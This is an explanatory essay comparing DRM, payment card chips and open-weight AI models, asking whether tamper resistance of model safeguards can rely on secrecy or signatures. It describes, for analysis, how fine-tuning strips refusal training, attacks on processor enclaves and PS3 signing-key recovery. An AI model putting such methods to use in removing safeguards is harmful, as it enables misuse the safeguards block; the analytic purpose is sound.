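# Protecting secrets versus preventing modification of released AI models

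## The two goals and the three kinds of system compared

Digital rights management (DRM) is technology that lets customers play or run content while limiting what else they can do with it. For example, someone who buys a film on Blu-ray can watch it, but the studio tries to stop them from copying it. With both DRM and payment card chips, a company hands over a device and relies on the person holding it never learning a secret inside.

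Some AI developers now have a problem that looks much the same. They publish their language models, the programs behind chatbots, as files that anyone can download, and they build in safeguards so that the models will not help with things like biological weapons. Anyone who downloads a file can try to remove the safeguards in private, with no deadline. DRM developers have dealt with that sort of opponent for decades, so their record is a natural basis for forecasting how well the safeguards will hold. The word "protect" tends to blur the difference between keeping people from learning something and keeping them from changing it, and whether the forecast applies depends on that difference.

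### Confidentiality and integrity

Confidentiality is the property that someone cannot learn a given piece of information. Integrity is the property that nobody has changed a thing without authority or, in practice, that someone who checks would notice the change. OpenSSF's *CIA Triad*, a glossary entry from the Open Source Security Foundation, gives the official American wording: "preserving authorized restrictions on information access and disclosure" for the first, "guarding against improper information modification or destruction" for the second. (The A in the title stands for availability, which plays no part in the comparison.)

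A sealed envelope keeps a letter confidential until someone opens it, but does much less to protect the letter's integrity. A dishonest courier who cannot read the letter can still burn it and deliver a forgery in an identical envelope, and a recipient who does not know the sender's handwriting will not notice. A signed public notice can protect integrity without confidentiality. If a court pins a judge's signed order to a shop door and keeps a copy at the courthouse, every passer-by can read the order, and anyone who doubts its date can check the copy. The same distinction applies to computers. Encryption alone can hide a message without proving who wrote it. A digital signature is a code that only the publisher can compute and anyone can check, and it shows that a message is unaltered without hiding its contents.

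Definitions of integrity vary more than the standard phrase suggests. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collects some two dozen on its page *integrity*. One requires "the prevention of the unauthorized modification of information". Another requires only that information not be changed "in an unauthorized and undetected manner", which is weaker and much easier to achieve. The court cannot stop a vandal from altering the notice with a pen, but it can make sure that the alteration shows. The weaker requirement also depends on a verifier, someone other than the vandal who looks at the notice, cares whether it is genuine and can disregard it if it is not. A device that does the same job is also a verifier.

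### Three things in an attacker's hands

*Separating Data Ownership and Device Ownership* (Schneier on Security, 2006), by the computer security writer Bruce Schneier, uses the example of a safe to describe the difficulty that DRM and card chips share. A safe in its owner's basement is also protected by the house and probably an alarm. A safe left with someone untrustworthy has no other protection, and that person, the holder, can take it anywhere, use any tool and try to open it for as long as they please.

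Ordinary secrecy involves a sender, a receiver and a separate attacker. When a customer sends a card number to an online shop, for example, the attacker is someone in between. The writer Cory Doctorow used this example in a talk to Hewlett-Packard's research group, Craphound's *drm talk for hp research* (2005), to show that DRM is odd because the attacker and the intended recipient are the same person.

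Blu-ray discs use an encryption scheme called the Advanced Access Content System, which its licensing body, AACS LA, describes in *Advanced Access Content System* (2012). The studio encrypts the film, and every licensed player contains a set of secret device keys. The player combines these with a block of data on the disc to compute another key, which unlocks the key to the film itself. Manufacturers must treat the device keys as "highly confidential". The attacker is the customer, who already has the disc, the player and the picture on the screen. The scheme protects the keys and, through them, an unencrypted copy of the film, so breaking it means learning a secret. Princeton CITP's *AACS*, a blog post from the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes one such break. A person using the name Arnezami published a "processing key", an intermediate value in the player's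 calculation, which apparently could decrypt every disc then in existence. A processing key is 128 bits long, or 32 hexadecimal characters, and using one does not require altering a disc.

The payment card's chip is a secure element, a tamper-resistant chip that uses a secret key without revealing it. At the till, the chip uses its key to compute a code from the details of the purchase. The bank can check the code and decline the payment. The attacker, who may be a thief or a dishonest cardholder, already has the chip and can make it produce codes. The chip protects the key, and a break means that the attacker learns the key and can produce valid codes without the card, perhaps from a clone that the bank cannot tell from the original. Keeping the key secret is only a means to the bank's actual goal of preventing forged payments.

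Schneier's essay shows that the consequences of breaking a card's security depend heavily on where the valuable thing is stored. A stored-value card holds the balance itself, so an owner who defeats the security can create money. The magnetic-stripe debit card he compares it with held no secrets, and the bank relied on its own database for everything. A modern chip card falls between the two because it holds a secret but not the money.

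The third system is an open-weight language model, which means that its developer publishes its trained parameters as a file anyone can download. Parameters are the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output, and most of them are called "weights". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) stresses that people can study, modify, share and run such a model on their own computers, and that the developer cannot recall it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In 2025 the company withdrew a faulty update of GPT-4o, which people used through its servers, but it cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had more than three million downloads a month when the paper was written.

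The attacker in this third case is anyone who downloads the model and wants help that the developer meant to block. This attacker already has the complete model, with no secret key withheld. The developer hopes to protect a limit on what the model does, and a break is a changed copy that does the blocked thing and remains useful. The copy must remain useful to count as a break because anyone can destroy a safeguard by scrambling the model's weights, which also makes the model useless.

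Casper and colleagues accept that enough further training on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only aim to make harmful changes difficult. Tamper resistance measures how much data, computation and skill it takes to restore a blocked ability while keeping the model useful. By this measure, a safeguard that costs an attacker ten million dollars to remove is better than one that costs ten dollars, even though both can be broken.

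| | Encrypted film | Payment card's chip | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the attacker is | The customer | A thief or a dishonest cardholder | Anyone who downloads the file |
| What the attacker already holds | The disc, the player and the picture on the screen | The chip, and the ability to ask it for codes | Every parameter, and the means to run and retrain the model |
| What the system protects | The keys and, through them, an unencrypted copy | The secret key, so that nobody can forge payments | A limit on what the model will do or is able to do |
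| What counts as a break | Someone extracts a key or an unencrypted copy | Someone extracts the key and can produce codes without the card | Someone makes a changed copy that does the blocked task and stays useful, at a cost they can afford |

### How a developer puts a limit into a model

The last column needs some explanation because a file of numbers is an unusual place to keep a rule. A language model writes text one fragment at a time. It converts the text so far into numbers, combines them with its parameters (the numbers in the file) in a long series of mostly simple calculations, and produces a score for every fragment that could come next. The model gpt-oss-120b has roughly 120 billion parameters. Facts and behaviors are generally spread across many parameters, so someone who has the file can see every number without seeing at a glance where a safeguard is. For the same reason, the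 developer cannot simply open the file and delete a dangerous paragraph.

Developers set the parameters by training. They show the model examples, measure how far its scores are from the desired ones, and adjust every parameter slightly to reduce the error. In the basic method, each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is all the parameters together, L(θ) is the error on the current examples, ∇L(θ) is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η sets the size of the adjustment. The first and by far the longest round of training, called pre-training, uses an enormous body of text and gives the model most of its knowledge.

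Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data, which changes its parameters. It uses the same rule as above, but with different examples and therefore a different error L. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical notes, and a law firm might fine-tune one on contracts.

Refusal training fine-tunes a model on examples of harmful requests answered with polite refusals. (Researchers also use the broader term "safety fine-tuning".) It changes how the model responds to such requests but does not necessarily remove what the model learned in pre-training. Someone with a copy of the model can fine-tune it again on examples in which the same kind of request gets a full answer. This attacker uses the same method as the developer, with different data, and applies it after the developer has finished.

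Unlearning means training a finished model to lose a chosen body of knowledge, not just to refuse questions about it. For instance, training might reward wrong or empty answers about dangerous viruses while keeping performance on everything else steady. If it works, an attacker who gets past the model's refusals still can't obtain the knowledge. However, it is not possible to tell from the model's answers alone whether the knowledge is gone or only hard to reach.

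Data filtering acts earlier, when the developer removes chosen material from the training data so that the model never reads it. An attacker who wants the missing ability then has to find suitable material and teach it to the model, rather than switch off a refusal. Deciding what to remove is hard. For example, texts on breaking into computers overlap heavily with texts on defending them. Casper and colleagues list how to separate such intertwined abilities as an open question. They also ask whether a model could work out dangerous things from harmless documents that pass the filter.

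Developers often release a fourth kind of safeguard with the model, separate programs that screen requests and answers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* distinguishes these from safeguards in the model itself because a holder can trivially disable them by running the model alone. They still help against accidents and unskilled users, but only safeguards in the parameters matter against a determined holder. The Institute reports that dozens of training examples can undo even current fine-tuned defences within minutes.

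### What the older record can and cannot be asked

The question is whether the record of systems that hide something from their holder predicts what will happen to systems that hide nothing but try to limit what the holder can turn them into.

There are decent reasons to expect that it does. The holder has the same advantages of time and privacy in both cases, and breaks spread in the same way. Schneier called the typical failure of these devices a "class break", in which one expert works out the attack and turns it into software that lets people with no expertise defeat every device of the same kind. Similarly, one person can fine-tune the safeguards out of a model and upload the result for everyone else. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

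The reasons for doubt come from the table. Arnezami's attack succeeded because a player has to use its keys inside the customer's home, where someone may capture them. An open-weight model has no key to capture, so it cannot fail in that way. But its developer also cannot rely on a secret that the holder lacks, so the success of a well-made card chip at keeping one may offer no reassurance.

Some of the older systems also guard against modification. Even the film scheme depends partly on integrity. AACS LA requires every device to store the licensing body's public key, which is not secret, in a way that resists malicious modification, because a player that accepted a substitute key would also accept forged signatures. Ross Anderson, in *Copyright and DRM*, a chapter in the third edition of his textbook *Security Engineering* (2020), recalls hobbyists who went through commercial programs with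 a debugger, a tool for inspecting and altering running code, and removed every call to the copy-protection routines. Changing a program to remove a restriction is much closer to what an attacker does to a model than stealing a key is. Anderson counts that contest among the reasons games consoles and the iPhone run only signed code. A console thus protects its integrity against its own owner, but it relies on hardware that checks each program and can refuse to run it, whereas a downloaded model runs on whatever machine the attacker chooses.

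## How a withheld secret protects films, payment cards and encrypted models

A Blu-ray disc holds nearly everything a player needs to show the film, and the studio withholds only the keys. Most of the Advanced Access Content System (AACS) is designed to let customers' players use those keys without the customers learning them. Payment cards also depend on a withheld key, but they have a large advantage because a card never has to give its holder what it protects. Some researchers propose distributing AI models similarly, as encrypted files that run only with a key or the owner's permission.

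### From the disc to the picture

AACS LA publishes the specification, including the cipher, so the film's protection rests entirely on the keys. Their 128 bits allow about 3.4 × 10³⁸ values, far too many for anyone to try. As AACS LA sets out, a player works through a chain of them:

1. It reads the media key block, a table on the disc that holds several differently encrypted copies of one key, the media key. It finds the entry that applies to it.
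2. From one of its device keys, it computes a processing key and decrypts the entry. The result is the media key.
3. It uses the media key, together with an identifier that home recorders cannot write to a blank disc, to unlock the title key.
4. It decrypts the film with the title key and sends the picture to the screen.

The identifier is there because a customer could otherwise copy the encrypted disc bit for bit without understanding any of it.

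The intermediate keys let AACS LA block one player from future discs while the rest keep working. Players have different device keys, which all lead to the same media key. If every player contained the same key instead, a single leak would expose every film, and AACS LA could not withdraw the key without disabling every player.

### How the licensing body replaces a leaked key

AACS LA calls this exclusion "revocation" and does it with a tree of keys that branches in two at every level. Each player has a position at the end of a branch and can compute every key in the tree except those on the path from that position up to the top.

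In a tree with four players, A and B are on the left branch and C and D are on the right. Player A can compute the keys that belong to B, C and D, but not its own. To revoke A, AACS LA encrypts the media key under A's key, which everyone except A can compute, so the media key block needs only one entry for the three other players. To revoke both A and B, it uses the left branch's key, which only C and D can compute. Revoking A and C takes two entries because they are on different branches. Each branch also has a separate set of keys for its own players, which AACS LA uses to write one entry that only B can open and another that only D can open.

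The real tree uses 31-bit device numbers, enough for about two billion players, and needs on average 1.28 entries for each revoked device. Each entry contains 16 bytes of key data, so revoking ten thousand scattered players would take roughly 200 kilobytes, a trivial amount on a disc that holds at least 25 gigabytes.

This design probably explains why the processing key that Arnezami published could open every disc then in existence. When a block has only one entry, all the players that can use it compute the same processing key. AACS LA can put a new block on later discs so that the published key won't open them, but discs already in people's homes keep the old block, so the key will always open them.

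A key that every player computes also doesn't reveal which player leaked it. Princeton CITP describes identifying the source, or "traitor tracing", as the scheme's other purpose, and criticized the authorities for a slow start on it. AACS LA later specified a new type of block with better long-term forensic capabilities. It says the older mechanism could respond to only a large but finite number of attacks, while the new one has no practical limit.

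Revocation works less well when many players share a set of device keys, which AACS LA permits. If someone extracts a shared set, AACS LA must either tolerate the leak or disable the players of customers who did nothing wrong. Independent Security Evaluators' *Content Protection for Optical Media* (2005) argued, before the first discs went on sale, that revocation did not adequately address the compromise of a whole class of devices. It favoured a rival scheme in which each disc carries its own protection code, but called that scheme's protection time-limited and held that "No device-side content protection system can withstand all attacks."

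The early leaks confirmed this. Attackers ran player programs on ordinary PCs, where the customer controls every place a program could put a key. They inspected the programs' memory with debuggers and found title keys and processing keys there.

### A key that stays in the chip

A payment card also has to use its key while in the customer's possession, but the bank can store that key on a single chip, called a secure element, that is built to resist inspection. The bank loads a unique key onto each card when issuing it. It usually computes this key from a master key and the account number, so that it can recompute the key when it needs to check a payment.

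At the till, the terminal sends the chip the amount, the date and a fresh random number. The chip adds a count of its transactions so far and computes

code = MAC(k; amount, date, random number, count),

where k is the card's key and MAC stands for message authentication code, a function whose result nobody can produce without k. The bank repeats the calculation and compares the results. A thief who records the code cannot use it again, because the next purchase will have a different random number and a different count. The chip has no command that outputs k. Someone with the card can collect codes, but working back from them to k would mean breaking the cipher.

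The remaining option is to attack the chip physically. An attacker can measure its power consumption while it computes, since small variations may depend on the key, or remove the packaging and probe the circuits. Manufacturers add shielding, sensors and deliberately irregular timing to make these attacks slow and expensive.

The larger modules in which banks keep their master keys often have a battery and a mesh of fine wires around the circuits, and they erase the keys if someone cuts the mesh. A payment card draws its power from the terminal, so it cannot do this while disconnected. Erasure works particularly well for protecting a secret because the bank has a backup and loses one machine, while the thief is left with a machine that no longer contains the keys.

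If an attack on a card succeeds anyway, the attacker has the key to one account. The bank blocks the card and posts a new one with a new key. The attacker can reuse the technique on other cards of the same type, but has to get hold of each card and repeat the work.

### Why a film is harder to protect than a card

The card's key is easy to defend for several reasons besides the quality of the chip. The key is short, so the manufacturer can concentrate its shielding on a tiny area. Each card has a different key, which limits the damage from any one theft. The key is also a random number with no value apart from the account it opens, so the bank can replace it whenever it suspects a theft.

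The device keys in a Blu-ray player share most of these advantages, but the film does not. It takes up tens of gigabytes, it is the same for every customer, and the studio cannot replace it after a leak. Most importantly, the player has to decrypt the film so that the viewer can watch it, which means delivering all of it in usable form, whereas paying with a card never requires anyone to see the key.

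Better hardware cannot prevent all copying. Even if every player and television contained a perfect chip and nobody ever extracted a key, a customer could still film the screen. The copy would be worse than the original, but it would be unprotected, and only one customer would have to make it. Laws against circumvention, such as the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, add a legal risk for anyone who breaks these schemes or sells tools for doing so, but they don't change what the customer receives.

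DRM's record is a poor guide to how well hardware can keep a secret, because films leak partly because chips and programs fail and partly because the studio has to hand over the film itself. To make a forecast for AI models, we have to determine which of these causes applies to them.

### Models that need permission to run

People can use a language model without seeing its parameters, just as a shop can accept a payment card without seeing its key. A developer could therefore distribute the model as an encrypted file and withhold the means of decrypting it. The model would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense, because people who had the file could not read the parameters. Keeping the parameters confidential would also protect their integrity, since a person who cannot read them cannot fine-tune the model to remove its safeguards.

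Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) briefly list this idea among the safeguards in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, produced jointly by Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and the Chinese developer Z.AI. They propose encrypting the parameters and managing the keys on the graphics processors (GPUs) that run most large models, so that a holder could run or modify the model only after an authorised decryption step. They consider these methods conceptually promising but note that they have "not yet been demonstrated at frontier model scale", that is, on the largest and most capable models.

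*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) works out the idea in much more detail. OML stands for open-access, monetizable and loyal, meaning that anyone can run the model on their own machine, the owner gets paid, and the model gives good answers only under the owner's rules. The user takes a question x and computes h(x), a short code tied to that question. The owner uses a secret key k to turn the code into a permission token, p = σ(h(x), k), and the user gives the locked model both x and p. With a valid token, the answer must stay within a small amount, ε_utility, of the original model's answer. Without one, it must differ by more than a larger amount, ε_robust. The extra computation is limited by ε_overhead.

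One attraction of the scheme is that it can keep users' questions private. The code h(x) can be a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the question without revealing it, so a hospital could run a diagnostic model without showing anyone its patients' records. However, Cheng and colleagues also want owners to enforce safety rules before the model answers, and an owner who cannot read a question cannot tell whether it concerns a vaccine or a weapon. The owner could still charge for use or cut off a known offender, but screening requests would require either seeing them or adding a mechanism that checks them on the user's machine.

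A developer cannot secure a model just by wrapping it in a program that checks for a valid token before running it. Anyone who can read the file can find the check, delete it and keep the original model, much as the hobbyists did with copy-protection routines. To prevent this, the parameters have to remain unreadable, or the check has to be so entangled with them that removing it ruins the model. Code obfuscation, which scrambles a program to make it hard to follow, adds almost no computation but has no provable guarantee of security.

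Fully homomorphic encryption offers far stronger protection. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The owner encrypts the parameters, the user's machine computes an encrypted answer, and the owner decrypts that answer only if the question came with a valid token. This is close to how the payment card works, because the user never receives the secret key in any form. However, Cheng and colleagues say the method often requires 1,000 to 100,000 times as much computation as normal, and they consider it infeasible for full-scale language models. At that rate, an answer that now takes one second would take between 17 minutes and 28 hours.

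That leaves the enclave, a protected area of a processor whose memory the machine's owner is not meant to read or alter. The developer encrypts the model under a key that only the enclave can use. The enclave checks the token, decrypts the parameters, runs the model and encrypts the parameters again before they leave. This slows the model only moderately. Cheng and colleagues ruled it out for models with billions of parameters because, they wrote, suitable GPUs were not yet commercially available. Such GPUs are now available. According to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, NVIDIA first shipped H100s with this protection in 2023, and Google announced a cloud service built on it in May 2025. Cheng and colleagues also describe a hybrid, in which the enclave holds only a small, essential part of the model, but they rate it as partially resistant to an attacker with full access.

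### What leaks through the answers

Even if a model is perfectly encrypted, a customer can train an imitation on its answers. This is like filming a movie from the screen, but much slower, because one showing reveals the whole film while each answer reveals only a little about the model.

Cheng and colleagues put a number on the leak with a standard result from learning theory. Suppose that an attacker collects N random questions with their authorised answers and trains the best-fitting imitation from a family of models that includes the original. With probability at least 1 − δ, its average squared error is at most ε once

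N ≥ C · (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

where d measures the complexity of the family and C is a constant. An imitation with half the error may thus need four times as many answers. For large networks d is enormous, so the formula allows a generous ration of answers. It gives the number that is certainly enough for an attacker, however, and a clever attacker may manage with fewer. An owner who stays below the limit has met a necessary condition for security without having proved that the model is safe. Cheng and colleagues also prove that no scheme of this kind is perfectly secure against someone with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers.

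In OML 1.0, the version they built, the owner publishes the parameters openly after training the model to give particular replies to a secret list of questions, which act as fingerprints. Companies that want to offer the model to the public must sign a licence, deposit money and report every use. Inspectors put the secret questions to public services. If a service gives the fingerprint reply and has no record of a permitted use, its operator loses the deposit. A company that leaves a fraction α of its use unreported escapes n tests with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. With 5% unreported and 100 tests, the probability is about 0.6%.

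In experiments, a model with about seven billion parameters could hold around a thousand fingerprints with hardly any loss of accuracy. With up to two thousand, at least about half survived ordinary fine-tuning. Fingerprinting may well work against a business with customers and a deposit to lose, but it does nothing about a person who runs the model in private, because no inspector can query a model on someone's own computer.

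### Enclaves in the hands of an attacker

Of these designs, only the enclave both hides a large model and runs at a tolerable speed, so the case for locked models depends mostly on it. Chipmakers now sell enclaves mainly to cloud customers, who want to hide their data from the company that owns the servers. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* describes the promise as private, unaltered data and correct computation. (TEE stands for trusted execution environment, the industry's name for an enclave.) Enclaves already had an uneven security record before that paper. In *SGX.fail*, van Schaik, Seto and colleagues describe how researchers repeatedly attacked SGX, Intel's original enclave technology, and how Intel kept patching it.

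In the autumn of 2025, academic researchers published three more attacks, all exploiting the path between the processor and its memory chips. The processor encrypts whatever it sends to memory. The attackers place an interposer, a small circuit board, between the two and watch or manipulate the traffic. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, manipulates the traffic, and KU Leuven warns that an attacker with access to the motherboard can do this without leaving a trace. WireTap only watches the traffic, as SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended WireTap's method to DDR5, the memory in current servers.

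| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the equipment | Under 50 euros | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Enclaves attacked | Intel SGX, AMD SEV | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| What the researchers obtained | Access to protected memory, for reading and writing | The key with which an Intel machine proves that it is genuine | The same kind of key from newer Intel machines, and signing keys from a protected AMD system |
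| Account | KU Leuven, Intel | SecurityWeek | Chuang and colleagues |

Listening works because of a compromise in the encryption, which always turns the same data at the same place in memory into the same encrypted result. An observer who learns what a few encrypted results stand for can recognise them later. Chuang and colleagues watched a processor sign a message, which involves looking up entries in a table according to successive pieces of a secret number. They recognised the entries, used them to recover the pieces, and worked out the key from those.

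They trace the weakness to the need to protect more memory. Intel's earlier enclaves on personal computers could protect only 512 megabytes, and the newer design uses weaker memory encryption so that it can protect up to a terabyte. Large models need the space. At half a byte per parameter, a model the size of gpt-oss-120b takes up about 60 gigabytes, more than a hundred times the old limit. A payment card can keep its 16-byte key inside its chip, but a server has to store most of a large program's data outside the processor.

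The stolen keys matter more to a model's developer than the data in memory. The developer's server would require an attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which software it is running, before sending out an encrypted model's decryption key. An attacker with the right stolen key can forge that statement. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the WireTap researchers as saying that the key they obtained allows an attacker to "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware". The server would then send the decryption key to an ordinary computer, and the attacker could decrypt the whole file at once instead of collecting billions of parameters from the memory traffic.

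Chuang and colleagues demonstrated something close to this when they passed NVIDIA's attestation check while running work on an unprotected GPU, and they presented an attestation from a different computer as their own. In another test, on a blockchain system called SECRET, they extracted one participant's key and used it to obtain the master key that every participant shares. A locked model is also a shared secret. The developer can encrypt it differently for each customer, but the underlying parameters are the same, so a successful attack on one machine reveals them all. The Unmitigated Risk timeline also lists a 2024 attack, HyperTheft, that extracted model weights from an enclave by studying encrypted data.

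These attacks need physical access, and TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's core. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, notes both conditions and says the attack takes three minutes. The conditions are serious obstacles in a guarded data centre, but a person who has downloaded a locked model to their own server already meets both. The price of the equipment is little protection either. Chuang and colleagues cite earlier work that put it at about $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

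The chipmakers do not dispute the results. Intel accepts that both Battering RAM and WireTap can expose attestation keys, but says its memory encryption does not cover attackers with an interposer. It recommends an optional integrity mode on newer processors, which can help against the kind of manipulation used in Battering RAM. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that physical attacks are out of scope and that the company plans no mitigation. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot fix the encryption in existing processors with an update.

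This position is defensible for cloud computing, since the customer can choose a provider that keeps its machines physically secure. But it concedes the main point for a locked model, because the person the developer wants to keep out owns the machine. The remedies that Chuang and colleagues report have the same limitation. Some services now verify that a processor is in a secure data centre, or accept only particular processors known to be in safe places. A developer who adopted those rules would no longer be releasing the model to the public in any meaningful sense, and might as well run it on its own servers.

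Enclaves may improve, and these studies don't prove that a large model can never be kept secret from the owner of the machine it runs on. But a failure would still be much harder to recover from than with a payment card. The developer could refuse to send the next model to a compromised processor, as AACS LA can revoke a player, but the leaked model would be an ordinary open-weight model from then on.

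### What users lose when the parameters are locked

A locked release would also take away much of what people value in open-weight models. Tse and colleagues list the benefits. Outside researchers can audit a model for biases and flaws and compare its behaviour with the developer's claims. Research on how models work internally often requires direct access to the parameters. Security teams can test a model with the same tools attackers would use, and can adapt the model to investigate break-ins on their own systems.

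Cheng and colleagues compare their ideal locked model to a compiled program, which people can run without seeing how it works. A hospital using such a model could still keep its records on its own premises instead of sending them to a company's servers. But if every question needed a fresh token from the model's owner, the hospital could not use the model when its internet connection was down. Researchers could still study the model's answers, as they do with models that run only on a company's servers, but they would need the owner's consent to look inside the model.

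People who want to change the model probably lose the most. Many people fine-tune open-weight models for regional languages or specialised work that the original developer has no commercial reason to support. The authorised decryption step that Tse and colleagues describe would allow a developer to let approved users do this inside an enclave. The developer would then decide whose changes were acceptable, and would need a way to tell a translator's training data from an attacker's.

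## Why detecting a change needs someone other than the attacker

A developer who wants people to study and adapt a model has to publish its parameters in readable form. Cryptography can reveal any change to such a file but can't prevent one. This protects a user who wants the original very reliably, but it does nothing to stop a user who wants the altered version, unless that user also needs something from another party who insists on the original.

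### What a signature guarantees

The simplest tool for detecting a change is a hash, a short code that anyone can compute from a file with a public formula. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit hash for a file of any size. Changing one parameter in a 60-gigabyte model gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same one. A user can therefore check a download by comparing its hash with the one the developer announced. But an attacker who takes over the developer's website can replace both the file and the announced hash, so that the two still match.

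A digital signature uses two keys to deal with this. The publisher keeps a private key and circulates a matching public key well in advance, for instance by building it into software. The publisher computes σ = Sign(private key, file) and releases σ with the file. Anyone can run Verify(public key, file, σ), which returns "accept" or "reject".

The standard guarantee covers an attacker who has the public key and can get the publisher to sign any number of files of the attacker's choosing. Such an attacker has only a negligible chance of producing a file that the publisher never signed, together with a σ that Verify accepts. This assumes that the private key stays secret and that certain mathematical problems are as hard as they appear to be.

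The guarantee does not cover editing. An attacker can change any byte of the file with ordinary software. Verify will reject the changed file, but only if somebody runs Verify on it.

### Signed models

Tools for signing models are quite new. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a program that signs and verifies models of any format and size. OpenSSF, which hosts the project, later turned the program's signature format into a standard. HiddenLayer, a security company that helps lead the work, says NVIDIA's model catalogue is already adopting it.

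Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows that the program's verify command requires the user to specify whose signature to expect. This is essential because anyone can sign a file under their own name, so a valid signature from a stranger proves very little. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes a public log of signing events that anyone can check a signature against, and explains that the system detects tampering when someone verifies the signature.

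A clinic might download a signed model from a third-party site where someone has secretly trained it to recommend one company's drug. The clinic runs the signature check, which rejects the model, and gets a clean copy elsewhere. The signature shows that the developer released the original, but not that the original gives good medical advice.

A person could download the same model and fine-tune it to stop refusing requests about weapons. The developer's signature would no longer match, but the altered model would run just as well, because the software that runs it needs only the weights. If that software required a valid signature, its owner could remove the check as easily as a check for a permission token. The person couldn't pass the altered copy off as the developer's, but wouldn't need to, because people looking for a model without refusals would want the altered version.

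Signing a model makes alterations detectable, but it doesn't make a blocked ability harder to restore, which is the kind of tamper resistance that matters for safeguards. Some of the vocabulary obscures this difference. Sigstore says that signatures make models "tamper resistant", and the subtitle of Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), an industry guide, refers to progress towards "tamper-proof" records. Both terms are used here to mean that alterations can be detected.

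### Making the owner's machine run the check

Games consoles show what it takes to enforce a signature against the device's owner. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019) describes a talk that year by Microsoft's Tony Chen on why this is difficult. In its account, PC security normally protects the owner from outside threats, whereas a console is like a nuclear shelter built on hostile territory.

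The usual solution is secure boot. When the console starts, its processor runs a small program called the boot ROM, which the manufacturer has built into the silicon and nobody can rewrite. The boot ROM reads the next program from storage and runs it only if its signature is valid. That program checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system, which checks each game. This chain of trust, as a UT Austin lecture on the Xbox explains, is meant to ensure that the system starts in a known, good state. The owner can still overwrite everything on the disk, but the console will not run the altered software.

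The owner might also try to avoid the check by running the game on another machine. Slides from the CHES (2002) conference on cryptographic hardware list copied games running on ordinary PCs among the things Microsoft wanted to prevent with the first Xbox. Consoles therefore tend to combine signatures with encryption, so that the software is readable only on hardware that performs the check.

### The PlayStation 3's signing key

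Sony's PlayStation 3 went on sale in 2006 with signed programs, a chain of trust and a hypervisor, a supervising program that runs beneath the operating system. It resisted hacking for four years, one of the best records of its generation. *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010) lists 12 months for the Xbox 360, one month for the Wii and 11 days for the iPhone.

They argued that the console lasted four years because Sony had originally let owners install Linux, so many skilled people had no reason to attack it. They put the figure at 12 months, counting from when Sony began to withdraw that option. A long record may therefore reflect the attackers' motives as much as the quality of the lock.

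The first breaks in 2010 bypassed the signatures. A USB device exploited a bug in the operating system, and attackers then altered the system in memory so that it would run copied games from the hard disk. The hypervisor could have stopped this but did not check whether the code it allowed to run was signed. Later, the team found a bug in the loaders, the programs that verify and decrypt other programs. A loader copied a list of banned programs into protected memory and relied on the length given in the list, so an overlong list could overwrite the loader's own code. The earliest links in the chain could not be updated or revoked, and the team concluded that the chain was already broken for every console sold.

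On 29 December 2010, they announced something worse. Sony used a signature scheme called ECDSA, in which each signature is a pair of numbers, R and S. The signer picks a random number m, computes R from m alone, and then computes

S = (e + kR) / m,

where e is the hash of the file and k is the private key. The signer has to pick a new m every time, and Sony had reused one. Two signatures with the same m have the same R, which gives the mistake away, and anyone can then solve for both secrets:

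m = (e₁ − e₂) / (S₁ − S₂) and k = (mS₁ − e₁) / R.

Real ECDSA uses very large numbers and a special kind of division, but small numbers and ordinary division show the idea. Suppose R = 3, the two hashes are 4 and 9, and the two values of S are 5 and 6. Then m = (4 − 9) / (5 − 6) = 5. The attacker can now calculate the private key, k = (5 × 5 − 4) / 3 = 7, using only values that were never meant to be secret.

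Engadget's *Hackers obtain PS3 private cryptography key due to epic programming fail?* (2010), published the same day, reported that people outside Sony could sign their own code. A console would check the forged program exactly as Sony had designed it to and accept it, because the check could establish only that the signer knew k, and people outside Sony now knew it too.

### The Xbox One's twelve years

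Microsoft's Xbox One, launched in 2013, did much better. *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (Chen, 2019) said that hackers had not enabled piracy or cheating on it in close to six years. Microsoft had designed a custom chip with AMD and treated everything outside it as hostile, including data from the hard drive and even from the memory chips, which the 2025 attacks on enclaves exploited.

RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the abstract of a conference talk, describes the rest of the design. Microsoft signed and protected each layer of software separately and changed the keys between versions, so that breaking one version did not let an attacker decrypt or run later ones. Only the boot ROM could not be replaced. Microsoft kept it very small, made it pause for random lengths and had it repeat important checks to hinder attacks that physically disturbed it.

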